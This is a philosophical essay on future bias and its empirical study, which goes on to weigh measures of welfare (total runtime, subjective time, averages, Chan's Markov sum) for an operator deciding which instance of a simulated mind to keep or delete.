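Parfit imagines waking up in a hospital where he has come for an operation. The surgeon needs the patient's cooperation, so there is no anaesthetic, and the pain is so bad that staff afterwards give patients a drug that makes them forget the last few hours. Parfit can't remember going to sleep. The nurse knows he is one of two patients, but not which. One had a ten-hour operation yesterday, and the other will have a one-hour operation later today. While she checks, he hopes he is the one who had the ten-hour operation.

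This is an example of *future bias*. *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a tendency to prefer, all else equal, that good events be in the future and bad events in the past. Someone with the opposite preference is *past-biased*, and someone with neither preference is *time-neutral*.

In the hospital, all else is not equal, because Parfit prefers ten hours of past pain to one hour of future pain. If an hour of past pain matters to him as much as *w* hours of future pain, then 10*w* must be less than 1, so *w* is below 0.1. For a time-neutral person, *w* is 1. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan has argued that for most of us *w* is zero, meaning that we give no weight to a pain or pleasure that is over.

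### Whether the preference is a mistake

Parfit's hope cannot change what happened yesterday, but the philosopher Tom Dougherty argued in 2011 that future bias can lead people who also dislike risk to make choices that leave them worse off whatever happens.

In a simple version with invented numbers, a hospital tosses a coin on Monday and keeps the result secret. If it landed heads, a patient will have ten hours of painful surgery on Tuesday, and if tails, four hours on Thursday. A drug will make her forget Tuesday either way. Still on Monday, the hospital offers to take an hour off the long operation if she will add an hour and a minute to the short one. She accepts, because the average pain hardly changes and the worst case improves.

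On Wednesday, she still doesn't know how the coin landed. If it landed heads, her pain is over, so she now considers heads the better result. The hospital offers to shorten Thursday's operation by an hour if the coin landed tails, in return for an hour and a minute of pain on Thursday if it landed heads. She accepts again, for the same reason as before.

| | Total pain if heads | Total pain if tails |
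|---|---|---|
| No deals | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| Monday's deal only | 9 hours | 5 hours 1 minute |
| Both deals | 10 hours 1 minute | 4 hours 1 minute |

The two deals together gave her an extra minute of pain however the coin landed. A time-neutral patient would refuse the second deal, because she would still count Tuesday's nine hours and see that the deal makes the worst case worse.

A defender of future bias could reply that the patient's dislike of risk is equally to blame, since someone who cared only about average pain would refuse both deals. The patient also can't protect herself just by thinking ahead. If she refuses Monday's deal but knows she will accept Wednesday's, she faces eleven hours and a minute on heads and three hours on tails, which is riskier still. She would have to tell the hospital on Monday to ignore whatever she says on Wednesday, and it is a little odd that she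 would need to guard against a rational preference in this way.

Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan make a related argument about regret in "Against Time Bias" (2015). Suppose a woman can have a two-week holiday in January or a weekend away in December. If she chooses January, she will spend most of the year wishing she still had the weekend to look forward to. A strongly future-biased person who wants to avoid regret might therefore choose the weekend and have less pleasure in her life. But perhaps she should ignore this regret, because it will come only from the holiday being over and not from discovering anything wrong with her choice.

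In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (2015), Dougherty holds that reason requires us to adopt an exchange rate between experiences and other goods, and that future bias makes it hard to keep this rate steady. Suppose a patient thinks on Monday that avoiding an hour of pain is worth losing a friend's good opinion. By Wednesday the pain is over and hardly matters to her, but she still cares about the friend. Her exchange rate has changed although she has learned nothing about pain or friendship.

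Defenders of the bias often appeal to relief. It makes sense to be glad that an operation is over, and on some theories of time this gladness responds to a real difference, because the present has moved past the pain. This argument is little help to people who think that past, present and future are equally real. They could argue instead that caring about the future is useful because we can affect it. That may explain why we have the bias, but it does not explain why Parfit should have it in the hospital, where he cannot affect either of his possible operations.

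A future pain may also be worse overall because we dread it first. If so, someone who prefers the pain to be past is just trying to suffer less and isn't biased. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* tests this explanation and finds that it explains, at most, some people's preferences some of the time. The explanation also seems too weak for the hospital case, where a few hours of dread would have to be as bad as nine hours of surgery. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, says it is surprisingly hard to justify even the ways of caring about time that common sense approves of.

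Several critics also find future bias suspiciously selective. If people prefer their own pains to be past but don't mind whether other people's are past or future, the preference looks more like an emotional reflex than a reasonable view about time. This argument depends on what people prefer, so experiments can test it.

### Paying people for past and future work

Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published the best-known early experiments in 2008 as *A Wrinkle in Time*. They asked people how much they should earn for five hours of typing data into a computer. Fernandes reports in *Is the future more valuable than the past?* (2018) that people asked for an average of $125.04 for work a month in the future and $62.20 for work a month in the past. Participants also awarded an accident victim 42% more when they imagined her suffering as still ahead.

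The gap appeared only when different people answered about the past and the future. People who answered both questions gave similar amounts. The researchers took this to mean that participants themselves thought the difference was irrational, but participants may also have wanted to look consistent.

The finding has not held up well. In *Replication*, El Habibi, Chan and colleagues (2022) closely repeated two of the 2008 studies, including the one on data entry, and did not reproduce the results. FORRT's atlas of replications also lists the result as a failed replication, under *A Wrinkle in Time*. In 2024, Caruso himself tried again with Latham and Miller. In *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?*, they asked 856 people about past or future data entry and found no difference in pay.

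The pay studies are weak evidence that people value past experience less. They are also somewhat indirect, because a fair wage depends on more than how unpleasant the work is. For example, someone who hasn't yet done the work may need to be persuaded to do it, but someone who has already done it can no longer refuse.

### Preferring a bad meal to be over

In *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future*, Greene, Latham, Kristie Miller and James Norton asked about preferences directly. Participants imagined being an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage. The ship serves bland food except on one day, when it serves the astronaut's favourite meal or, in another version, their least favourite. The astronaut wakes up and can't remember whether that day has passed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they would prefer to learn that the meal came yesterday, or that it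 will come tomorrow. Other participants answered the same questions about an astronaut called Freddie.

The researchers analysed answers from 813 people, converting them so that a score above 4 meant future bias. The average was 5.76 for people's own meals, and a majority wanted the good meal in the future and the bad one in the past. Scores were much closer to 4 for events the astronaut would not experience, such as a town on Earth giving them a prize or someone there releasing embarrassing photographs of them.

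In this study, the past and future meals were equally good or bad, so the preference might have been only a tiebreaker. Greene and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with a ratio like the one in Parfit's hospital. Participants compared ten meals in the past with one tomorrow. The researchers excluded 220 of the 522 participants for missing questions or failing an attention check, and the other 302 answered as follows:

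| Meals | Preferred ten in the past | Preferred one in the future | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own disliked meals | 62.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Freddie's disliked meals | 77.1% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Own favourite meals | 65.7% | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| Freddie's favourite meals | 64.9% | 16.2% | 18.9% |

Most people agreed with Parfit about bad experiences, and would rather have had ten disliked meals in the past than face one more. But they would not give up ten past favourite meals for one in the future. Assuming each meal is equally good or bad, most participants gave a past meal a weight (*w*) relative to a future one of less than 0.1 for disliked meals and more than 0.1 for favourite ones. This counts against Sullivan's claim that past experience has no weight for us, at least where pleasure is concerned.

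The difference between pleasure and pain also gives the critics another argument. If future bias were a sensible response to an experience being over, it should presumably affect both alike. Caruso and colleagues discuss the idea that the difference may arise because we feel relief when a pain ends but have no equally strong feeling when a pleasure ends. This would explain the difference without showing that it is reasonable.

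Small changes to the question can also reverse the answer. The early astronaut study asked people how much they agreed with a statement. *Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time-Biases* (2021) describes a later study that used the same story but gave people a slider running from a strong preference for yesterday to a strong preference for tomorrow. Most of them wanted the bad meal to be tomorrow.

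The researchers suspected that the slider looked like a timeline, so people felt they were choosing where to put the meal and wanted a chance to make it less bad. For example, an astronaut who knows a bad meal is coming could save some of today's bland food. The 2021 study found no sign that people were making specific plans like this. The results fitted a vaguer habit of treating future events as if they might still turn out better.

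Greene and colleagues mention an earlier study involving electric shocks, in which people showed less future bias when they believed they could affect the past. Preferences about events outside our control may therefore be a poor guide to what people would choose when they do have control, as the operator of a simulated mind does.

### Judging for somebody else

People who delete an instance are usually deciding for another mind, so it matters whether future bias weakens when we judge for others. Parfit thought it did. He imagines living in exile and learning that his dying mother faces months of terrible pain. A day later, he hears that she has already suffered and died. He says this would not comfort him, although he would be greatly relieved to learn that a pain of his own was over.

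One complication in his example is that if his mother's suffering is over, she has also died sooner, which could be a reason to wish the suffering were still to come. He considers a version in which she is still alive, and admits that he would then be less distressed to learn that her pain was past. She would presumably look back on it with indifference, and he would be taking her attitude into account.

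In the first astronaut study, the average score for meals was 5.76 for oneself and 4.87 for Freddie. The bias was weaker for Freddie, but most people still had it. A repeat of the questions about Freddie with 353 new participants found the same thing. With ten meals against one, the scores for oneself and Freddie did not differ significantly.

Perhaps participants cared about the timing of Freddie's meals because they knew enough about him to imagine being him. In the original pay experiments, people gave themselves 60% more for future work than for past work, but made no such distinction for a randomly chosen local person, whom they knew nothing about. Caruso and colleagues tested this explanation in another experiment, with 834 people. They asked participants to imagine a medical implant that releases a drug, causing a day of pain or pleasure. The patient was the participant, their best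 friend or a stranger, and the drug had been released two days ago or would be released in two days. Half the participants first spent a minute picturing a related scene in detail, while the others did simple sums.

Picturing the scene made no reliable difference to the bias. Adding the two groups together, these are the proportions who gave the future-biased answer:

| Whose experience | Day of pain | Day of pleasure |
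|---|---|---|
| One's own | 45% | 33% |
| Best friend's | 42% | 29% |
| Stranger's | 31% | 29% |

The bias about pain looks weaker for strangers, but no difference between the groups remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Overall, 34% of participants were future-biased, 29% were past-biased and 37% had no preference. Unlike the astronaut studies, this one offered "no preference" as a separate answer, which may partly explain why the bias was so much less common. The researchers excluded 673 of the original 1,507 participants, so the sample may be unusual.

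These results undermine the claim that we are future-biased only about ourselves, and one argument that the bias is irrational relies on that claim. Operators may still have the bias when they decide for somebody else.

### What surveys say about copies

None of these studies covered simulated minds. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers whether a person survives if a digital emulation replaces their brain. Just over half said the person dies, and just over a quarter said the person survives. About 40% said a person dies in a teletransporter that rebuilds them out of new matter, and about 35% said the person survives.

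Even if these philosophers are right that uploading is death, restarting an existing program from a file may not be. One might think a person cannot move from a brain to a computer, but a mind that has always been software can move between computers. The survey also didn't ask about two instances at different points of a life.

Studies of the general public have mostly asked whether uploading is acceptable. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found in 2018 that people who knew more science fiction were more likely to approve of uploading, and people more prone to sexual disgust were more likely to condemn it. These findings help predict who will object to uploading, but disgust is not obviously a reason to think that an upload has less to lose when it is stopped.

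*The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, which contains Wei Dai's choice between one copy and a gamble on a hundred, links to an informal LessWrong poll from June 2010 called "Poll: What value extra copies?" LessWrong often discusses copying, so people who answer such a poll there are likely to have unusual views, and even a large majority would be weak evidence of what most people think.

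A more useful survey could describe one act in two ways. It could tell half the participants that an operator is about to delete a past version of a mind, and the other half that the operator is about to stop someone who has seventeen good days left. If the first group minded less, this would suggest that the word "past" was affecting their judgment. Even if both groups agreed, they could both be wrong. Caruso and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about as many people think one *should* be future-biased as are future-biased. This shows that people tend to approve of the preference, but the arguments about coins and holidays concern whether they ought to.

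### Why the bias does not discount an earlier instance

Even if future bias is rational, it gives the operator no reason to count the earlier instance's days for less, because none of those days are over. At the end of clock day 10, ten days of experience have happened, and a future-biased operator gives each a weight of *w*, for a total of 10*w*. Keeping the later instance adds ten future days, which brings the total to 10*w* + 10, while keeping the earlier one adds seventeen, which brings it to 10*w* + 17. The difference is seven days whatever *w* is, because the past days are the same in both cases.

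Someone might object that the repeated week is past in the order of the life, even though it is still to come in calendar time. These two orders agree in ordinary lives, so we cannot tell from the hospital case which of them we care about. But suppose the nurse tells Parfit that his operation will take place *last* week, and that a time machine is waiting to take him there. He would surely dread it as much as an operation this afternoon. If so, what matters is whether the pain is still ahead in the life of the person who will feel it. For the earlier instance, days 4 to 10 are ahead in both orders.

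The later instance's memories would not reassure the earlier one either. Suppose the earlier instance is about to have an hour of painful surgery, and the nurse says that another instance down the corridor had the same operation a week ago and remembers it well. This might be useful if the earlier instance wants to know what to expect, but the hour would be just as painful.

If we instead treat the two instances as a single person who has already had the week once, a strong future bias makes the replay *more* attractive. If *w* is 0.1, the seven remembered days now count as only 0.7 of a day, while the seven to come count in full. Kent's muted gratitude for a repeated year must therefore come from something other than future bias, such as the thought that repetition adds little.

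Future bias also does not give the operator a general reason to prefer one instance to the other. Suppose that day 9 included ten hours of surgery. The later instance is relieved that the surgery is over. If the operator rewinds the mind to day 3, the instance that continues will have the surgery ahead of it. This is a reason not to rewind, just as a wonderful day 9 might be a reason to rewind. But a time-neutral operator would also object to the rewind, because it would add ten hours of pain to the ten that have already happened.

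## Calculations that test total runtime as a measure of welfare

An operator who objects to a second ten hours of surgery is adding up experience across two instances. We can do the same for everything a simulated mind goes through. Let *w* stand for how well off an instance is at a given moment, with positive numbers for good moments and negative numbers for bad ones. The mind's total welfare is then

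*W* = Σᵢ ∫ *wᵢ*(*t*) d*t*

The integral covers the time one instance runs, and the sum covers all instances. In the twenty-day example, each day is worth one unit, so *W* is the total runtime in days.

This measure counts a good hour the same whether it falls on day 4 or day 14, and whether it occurs in the original instance or a restarted one. It also counts experiences that leave no trace, so it correctly includes the suffering of the man who is tortured and then restored to his earlier condition. An operator can use it without deciding which instances are the same person, and needs to know only which instances ran, for how long, and have some idea of how pleasant each life is.

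Drawing up the list can be difficult. Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* discusses a thought experiment in which the people of China telephone one another to carry out the functions of a brain. For a functionalist, this creates a collective mind, and the citizens are still conscious too. A computer that simulates a thousand people for a day might therefore contain a thousand days of experience or a thousand and one. We can ignore this difficulty in the twenty-day example, which has two clearly separate instances.

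### Twenty days or twenty-seven

At the end of clock day 10, the first instance has lived ten days, and the second has just started from the state saved at the end of day 3. Suppose the one the operator keeps can run to day 20 of its life, which for the second includes the three days before the save. Keeping the first gives a total of 10 + 10 = 20 days, and keeping the second gives 10 + 17 = 27. If the second replays days 4 to 10 exactly, seven of the 27 days are repeats, so there are 20 distinct days either way.

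More generally, suppose a life lasts *L* days, and the operator stops it after day *a* and resumes it from the end of an earlier day *b*. The total runtime is *a* + (*L* − *b*) days instead of *L*, so the rewind adds *a* − *b* days, the length of the period it undoes. An operator who wanted the highest total should wait until day 20 is nearly over, return the mind to the start of day 1, and repeat this as often as the hardware allows.

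The result changes if the hardware will last for only ten more days. Both choices then give 20 days of total runtime, because the computer runs for ten more days whichever state it loads. But the first instance would live days 11 to 20, for 20 distinct days altogether, while the second would live days 4 to 13, for only 13. Total runtime therefore doesn't measure the loss of days 14 to 20.

If the second instance receives new inputs and diverges at once, none of its days repeat the first's. Letting it run to day 20 gives 27 distinct days, against 20 for keeping the first. Total runtime and distinct experience therefore both favor stopping the first instance. No remaining instance would then have its memories of days 4 to 10, a loss that neither measure counts. Someone who would still keep the first instance must think this loss outweighs seven good days. With only ten days of hardware left,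 the two options tie on both measures, so giving even a small weight to the lost memories would favor keeping the first instance.

As long as the days are equally good, then, total runtime never gives the operator a reason to keep the later instance.

Replacing one mind with another that is equally happy also leaves the total unchanged. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an operator could delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a fully developed copy of a newer one, and that economic pressure could make this very common. They add that if death is bad in itself, and not only because of the life it prevents, rapid turnover means more of this badness for each year lived. We could include this in the sum by subtracting *c* days for every ending, though we would need another theory to determine *c*. A hundred minds that live for one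 day each would then score 100 − 100*c*, and one mind that lives for a hundred days would score 100 − *c*. If *c* is half a day, the scores are 50 and 99.5.

*The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes Peter Singer, who compares this way of thinking to treating sentient beings as receptacles, so that it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as its contents can be poured into another. *Separateness of Persons* replies on behalf of utilitarians with the example of an art lover who values each painting separately, and who might sacrifice one for the sake of others but still regret losing it. A utilitarian operator could regret each deleted mind in the same way. This fairly answers the charge of callousness, but the operator would still make the same deletions.

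### One good day a hundred times

Suppose an operator wakes a mind in the morning, gives it a very good day, and resets it overnight to its state that morning. The operator does this a hundred times, varying the events so that no day is an exact repeat. The total runtime is a hundred good days, the same as if the mind had never been reset. Yet most of us would probably feel that the mind had missed a great deal.

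In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman argues that the value of a life is not the sum of how well off someone is at each moment. He imagines two lives with equal sums, one that rises from deprivation through years of struggle to a contented old age and one that begins happily and declines into misery. He thinks most people would prefer the first, but not because happiness counts for more when it comes late. If a politician knew nothing else about his life, he would probably not mind whether his ten successful years came in his thirties or his fifties, but he would mind if he learned that one decade would reward a long effort and the other would come just before a collapse.

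Velleman also imagines someone whose first ten years of marriage are unhappy. In one version, the marriage then becomes a good one. In the other, the couple divorce and the person immediately remarries happily. This person may be equally well off from day to day in both versions, but the bad years led to something in the first and were wasted in the second.

A mind that is reset each day cannot build on what it did the day before. It could make a new friend on each of a hundred reset days, but none of those friendships could last beyond the day. If Velleman is right, the hundred reset days could be worth much less to the mind than a hundred successive days, even if every moment is as pleasant.

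A natural reply is that each reset day feels as good to the mind living it. Richard Kraut takes roughly this position in his chapter *Well-Being and Time*, which shares its title with Velleman's article. He holds that we should judge a whole life by adding the good and subtracting the bad, and that its story matters only when it affects our experience. *A new well-being atomism* (2022) also holds that the value of a life depends only on the value of each of its moments. Someone with this view can still prefer the successive days if their moments would be better, perhaps because old friends are better company. But if we stipulate that the moments are equally good, they must judge the two options equal.

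Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, asks why it would matter that someone's well-being rises over time. If a rise is good in itself, a day that improves from morning to night gives the reset mind a hundred rises, but also a hundred falls. If a rise is good because earlier efforts cause later success, the mind gains only from efforts that succeed by the evening.

Velleman does not give us a number to replace the sum. He accepts that being well off at a moment is good for us whatever it adds to the whole life, so the ninety-ninth reset day is still good for the mind while it lasts. But he suspects that no amount of momentary happiness can make up for certain defects in a life. If so, there may be no answer to how many reset days are worth one successive day.

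Velleman's view of animals is harder to accept. He assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, and so cannot care which sequence of good moments it has. He concludes that these moments do not add up for the cow, and that death does not harm it. Total runtime would then be meaningless as a measure of a simulated cow's welfare. But this view also seems to imply that an hour of pain is no worse for a cow than a minute. If we reject that, we accept that experiences can add up for a creature that cannot think of itself as lasting through time, and it is then difficult to deny that good days can add up for a mind that forgets them.

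*For what X would you be indifferent between living X days*, a question on LessWrong, asks how many days of life you would need in exchange for ten ordinary days if you forgot each day when it ended. If total runtime measured welfare, the answer would be exactly ten. One person answered somewhere between 11 and 20, which makes a forgotten day worth between half and nine-tenths of an ordinary one. Another answered about 10,000, which makes it worth a thousandth. A third said that no number would be enough.

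Both low and high answers have unwelcome implications. The person who asked the question notes that, on some views of identity, someone with a low answer should place a high value on short-lived copies of themselves. Someone with a high answer should place almost no value on experiences they completely forget, presumably including many dreams. The person who answered 11 to 20 explained that ten days leaves little time to build on one's experiences anyway, and that continuity might be worth vastly more over fifty years. If this is right, a fixed discount for forgotten days cannot correct total runtime, because the discount would depend on how long the mind could otherwise have continued.

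### Clock time, computing steps and subjective time

The formula adds up moments over time, but a simulated mind can run at any speed its hardware permits, so we have to specify which kind of time we mean. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, hold that when the duration of an experience matters in itself, the relevant duration is subjective. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes their example of an upload that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain, so the outside world seems a thousand times slower. The upload would have over eight minutes to watch a dropped cup that took half a second to reach the floor. Shulman and Bostrom apply the principle to longer lives and conclude that a mind that experiences thousands of subjective years in a calendar year gains thousands of years of well-being.

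The choice of clock can reverse the operator's decision. Suppose the second instance moves to a machine that runs it at ten times normal speed, while the first stays at normal speed. The second will live days 4 to 20 in 1.7 clock days, and the first will take ten clock days to finish. Suppose also that the fast machine uses a more efficient program, which needs half as many computing steps for each simulated day but produces the same experiences. The totals, including the ten days already lived, are as follows:

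| What the operator counts | Keeping the first instance | Keeping the second instance |
|---|---|---|
| Clock days | 20 | 11.7 |
| Computing steps, in days of the original program | 20 | 18.5 |
| Subjective days | 20 | 27 |

Computing steps are the easiest to rule out. If they were what mattered, an engineer who made the program less efficient would make the mind better off, although it would notice nothing. (An exception might be a change so wasteful that it amounted to running the mind twice.)

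Measuring welfare by clock time also gives strange results. If a mind running at ten times normal speed experienced an hour of painful surgery, the hour would count as six minutes of pain. One of Hanson's retired ems, running at a thousandth of normal speed, would take twenty years to experience a pleasant week, which would count as twenty years of pleasure.

Even so, Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that we should not measure pleasure and pain by subjective time. He first distinguishes how long we judge an experience to be from how long it feels. If a woman is in pain for six minutes but always believes it lasted five, she is no better off for her mistake. So if subjective duration matters, it must be felt duration, and we need to know what this feeling consists of.

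One theory is that time feels slow when our thoughts run fast compared with the events around us. This would explain reports from people in danger, such as a student who felt that the car took five minutes to stop after its steering failed at 60 miles an hour. Mogensen finds the theory plausible, but sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because the sufferer's thoughts are moving faster. On another theory, consciousness comes in separate frames, like a film, and an experience feels longer when it has more frames. But a mind with unbroken consciousness seems possible. If we counted each unbroken stretch as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second.

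Mogensen does find one way that extra frames could mean extra pain. Short gaps of unconsciousness might separate the frames and shrink when the frames come faster. If each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap lasts *y*, eliminating the gaps would multiply the pain by 1 + *y*/*x*. For the pain to become ten times worse, the gaps would have to start out nine times as long as the frames. The pain would be worse only because it filled more clock time, so this would not show that felt duration matters in itself.

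Mogensen questions the claim that simulated minds make the case for subjective time obvious. In Mogensen's example, tiny probes record Simone's neural activity throughout her life. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times, in less than an hour on one machine and over several decades on another. Her copies seem to have equally good lives because they have the same experiences, but Mogensen asks in what sense the experiences are the same. If we compare two copies an hour after each starts, one may have finished her life while the other is still a baby. If we compare their childhoods instead, we are already using subjective time to line them up.

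Mogensen shows that two experiences can differ in how good or bad they are even if their moments can be paired so that each pair matches. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second. If the same mind felt the same pain for two seconds, we could match every moment of the shorter pain with a moment of the longer one, yet the longer pain would be worse. This doesn't count against subjective time as a measure of welfare, because the mind runs for twice as long at the same speed, so its subjective time also doubles.

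Pauses give us a better reason to doubt that clock time measures welfare. A computer can run a mind slowly by carrying out each step at the usual speed and waiting before the next. If pausing an instance overnight adds nothing to its welfare, many tiny pauses should add nothing either, so this slow run is worth no more than a fast one. Mogensen leaves some room for this, noting that if consciousness has gaps, Simone's slower copies might not spend more clock time having experiences. The argument does not apply to a machine that carries out each step slowly without waiting, but it would be odd if a mind's welfare depended on which kind of slow machine it ran on.

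*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends subjective time in response to Mogensen. It argues that experience has to keep pace with the processes that produce speech and action. Otherwise, a slowed-down mind could be talking to you now but have experienced the conversation some time ago. The paper then distinguishes the "container view," on which well-being is an amount of value that the universe contains, from the "subject view," on which well-being is valuable only because it is valuable to someone. It argues that a change in subjective time changes how much well-being happens to a given amount of subject.

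People who share Mogensen's doubts about the speed of thought may not accept the subject view, but those doubts are strongest when only our thoughts speed up, as in the skidding car example. When the whole simulation runs at ten times normal speed, the surgery, the pain and the recovery speed up along with the thoughts. The mind could not tell from its experience that its hour of pain lasted only six minutes on the clock.

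Felt duration is also difficult to measure. Mogensen's summary of his argument, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, reports that some psychologists think experiments cannot separate it from judged duration. Comparisons between species rely on indirect signs, such as how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady. The threshold is about 60 flashes a second for humans and 146 for the pied flycatcher, but this does not prove that a day feels more than twice as long to the bird. Two instances of the same program are easier to compare, because the operator knows that one passes through the same states ten times as fast. Subjective days seem the best unit for these instances, at least.

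### Counting averages and futures

If adding up days gives the wrong answers, we might take an average instead. In the twenty-day example, every day is worth one unit, so the average per day is the same whatever the operator does. If we average over instances, the result depends on whether the second instance ever started, even if it ran for only a moment. If the operator keeps the second instance and stops the first, the two live 17 and 10 days, for an average of 13.5. If the operator stops the second instance as soon as it starts, the two live almost no time and 20 days, for an average of about 10. If the operator cancels the restart before it happens, there is only one instance, and the average is 20. On this measure, the operator should cancel the restart, but if the second instance has already been running for a second, the operator should keep it and stop the first.

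Averages are even less reliable when life is bad. The discussion of *Timeline Utilitarianism* points out that if the average is negative, adding more bad lives raises it as long as they are less bad than the average. If a mind has lived ten days worth −4 each, seven more days at −2 would raise its average to about −3.2 but add 14 units of suffering.

Tim Chan, in *Markov utilitarianism as universalized prudence*, proposes a different kind of sum. A prudent person cares about how they feel now and about each experience they might have next, in proportion to how likely it is. Chan writes this as

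*V*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ Σ *P*(*t* → *t′*) *V*(*t′*)

Here *t* is a type of experience, *r*(*t*) is how good it is at the time, and *P*(*t* → *t′*) is the chance that it continues as *t′*. The factor γ allows the future to be discounted. Chan turns this into an ethics by adding up *V* over every type of experience, whoever has it, and counting each type once. An earlier post, *What if exact copies don’t matter but future experiences still do?*, explains that exact copies of an experience in some sense happen to the same "someone," who feels it only once. The sum therefore gives no extra weight to identical runs, which is a disputed position. It differs from a count of distinct days because the value of each experience includes the value of the experiences that may follow it.

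We can try this on the twenty-day example by treating each day as one type of experience and leaving out the discount. Day 20 is worth 1. Day 19 is worth 2, because it is good in itself and leads to day 20. Continuing back to day 1, which is worth 20, we get a total of 210 if the operator keeps the first instance. If the operator keeps the second and the replay is exact, the total is still 210, because the same twenty days occur in the same order. But if there are only ten more days of hardware, the second instance reaches only day 13, and the total is 91.

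If the second instance diverges at once, day 3 has two different continuations. *Tim Chan's Shortform* suggests setting each one's probability to its share of all possible continuations, so we can give each a probability of one half. One branch lasts seven days and has a total of 28, and the other lasts seventeen days and has a total of 153. Days 1 to 3 are worth 15, 14 and 13, because each branch counts for half of their future. Adding these three days to the two branches gives 223.

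The table compares this measure with the others. The last row counts only the longest single line of life, from day 1 to the last day that any instance reaches. Each cell gives the score for keeping the first instance, then the score for keeping the second.

| Measure | Replay to day 20 | Replay, ten more days | Divergence, to day 20 | Divergence, ten more days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total runtime | 20, 27 | 20, 20 | 20, 27 | 20, 20 |
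| Distinct days | 20, 20 | 20, 13 | 20, 27 | 20, 20 |
| Chan's sum | 210, 210 | 210, 91 | 210, 223 | 210, 114.5 |
| Longest line of life | 20, 20 | 20, 13 | 20, 20 | 20, 13 |

Chan's sum gives much more weight to keeping the later instance than total runtime does. When time is short, the sum strongly favours keeping the first instance, whether or not the second diverges, because seven more days at the end of a long life add to the future of every earlier day. When both instances could reach day 20 and the second diverges, the sum favours the second by only 6%, compared with 35% for total runtime.

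Chan's formula also favours lives that improve. If a mind has a day worth 1 and then a day worth 3, the second day counts twice, and the total is 7. In the opposite order, the total is 5. This fits the preference Velleman describes, but he would not accept the explanation, because he denies that any formula can calculate a life's value from the amounts and order of its good moments. Chan's formula gives the same score to a politician who wins an election after years of effort and one who gives up and wins the lottery, provided that they feel equally good at each moment.

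We can also apply the formula to the LessWrong question. If we divide the days into smaller and smaller moments, the score for a stretch of life grows with the square of its length. Assuming that a mind that forgets a day does not count as a continuation of the mind that lived it, ten connected days are worth about a hundred separate ones, which is far more than 11 to 20 but far less than 10,000.

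Chan's main argument against ordinary sums concerns merging. Suppose a thousand minds each have a good moment worth 1. In the first case, one of them then continues as a mind that suffers, with a value of −10, and the other 999 end. In the second, all thousand merge into the suffering mind. The ordinary total is 990 in both cases, because the same experiences occur. Chan thinks the second case is clearly worse, since all the minds are heading for the suffering. Chan's sum gives 980 for the first case and −9,010 for the second. Chan later discovered a similar case in a working paper by the philosopher Tim Campbell. One could object that the second case contains no more suffering than the first, but before the merger, a thousand minds would have reason to dread what was coming, instead of one.

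Chan also argues from a case in which ten exact copies of a mind, each with a welfare of 10, are offered a future with only one copy, whose welfare is 20. Each could gladly accept, since none would notice the others' absence, and nobody else is affected. Yet the ordinary total would fall from 100 to 20. Anyone who thinks each copy has its own experience will answer that nine experiences would be missing, and that a mind's failure to notice this is not evidence against it.

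A more general difficulty is that late experiences count many times although they happen once. Suppose a mind has nineteen days worth 1 each and a terrible last day worth −15. Its ordinary total is 4, so on day 1 it has more good than bad ahead of it. But Chan's sum counts the first day once, the second day twice, and so on up to twenty times for the last day, which makes the total −110. Chan replies that impartiality means counting every moment's future equally, even if the arithmetic looks jarring. That may be fair to all the moments, but it implies that we should regret a life that looked worth living when it began.

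### One mind with all the hardware

When hardware is scarce, a pure sum of welfare can be highest if a single mind gets all of it. Suppose an operator has a million days of running time. One mind gets 1.01 units of welfare from each day, and every other mind gets 1. Sharing the time equally among a large population gives a total of about 1,000,000, while giving it all to the first mind gives 1,010,000. That mind need not be lonely if the operator can imitate other people without simulating their experiences, though Kent doubts this is possible.

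This mind might not even get a long life. If its best day is worth 1.5, the operator can reset it to the start of that day a million times, for a total of 1,500,000. Counting only distinct days excludes exact repeats but, as Kent warns, not trivial variations on them. It also still counts a million new days lived by one mind.

Adding up welfare can have a similar effect when only one person's interests are considered. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that a small chance of anti-ageing treatment and uploading could place most of someone's expected well-being in the far future. To use invented numbers, a one in a thousand chance of living for a million years is worth a thousand expected years, far more than the rest of an ordinary life. Their argument is about what is good for a person, not how to divide hardware among minds. But if an operator also added up welfare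 across minds, raising one mind's chance of such a life by a tenth of a percentage point would count as much as the last twenty years of fifty other minds.

Chan's sum makes the concentration worse. Without a discount, one mind that lives for 1,000 days scores 500,500, while ten minds that each live for 100 days score 50,500 in total. Discounting the future with a γ of 0.9 a day narrows the gap to about 9,910 versus 9,100. But at that rate, a day of pain a month from now has only about 4% of the weight of a day of pain today, which seems a serious drawback to accept for sharing the hardware more evenly.

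The operator could instead count each additional day of a mind's life for less, for example by taking the square root of each mind's lifetime total before adding. A thousand days for one mind would then score about 32, and a hundred days for each of ten minds would score 100. But this rule requires the operator to know which instances belong to the same mind. In the twenty-day example, keeping the second instance gives a total runtime of 27 days whether the two instances are one mind or two. With square roots, it scores 5.2 if they are one mind that has lived 27 days, but 7.3 if they are two minds that have lived 10 and 17 days.
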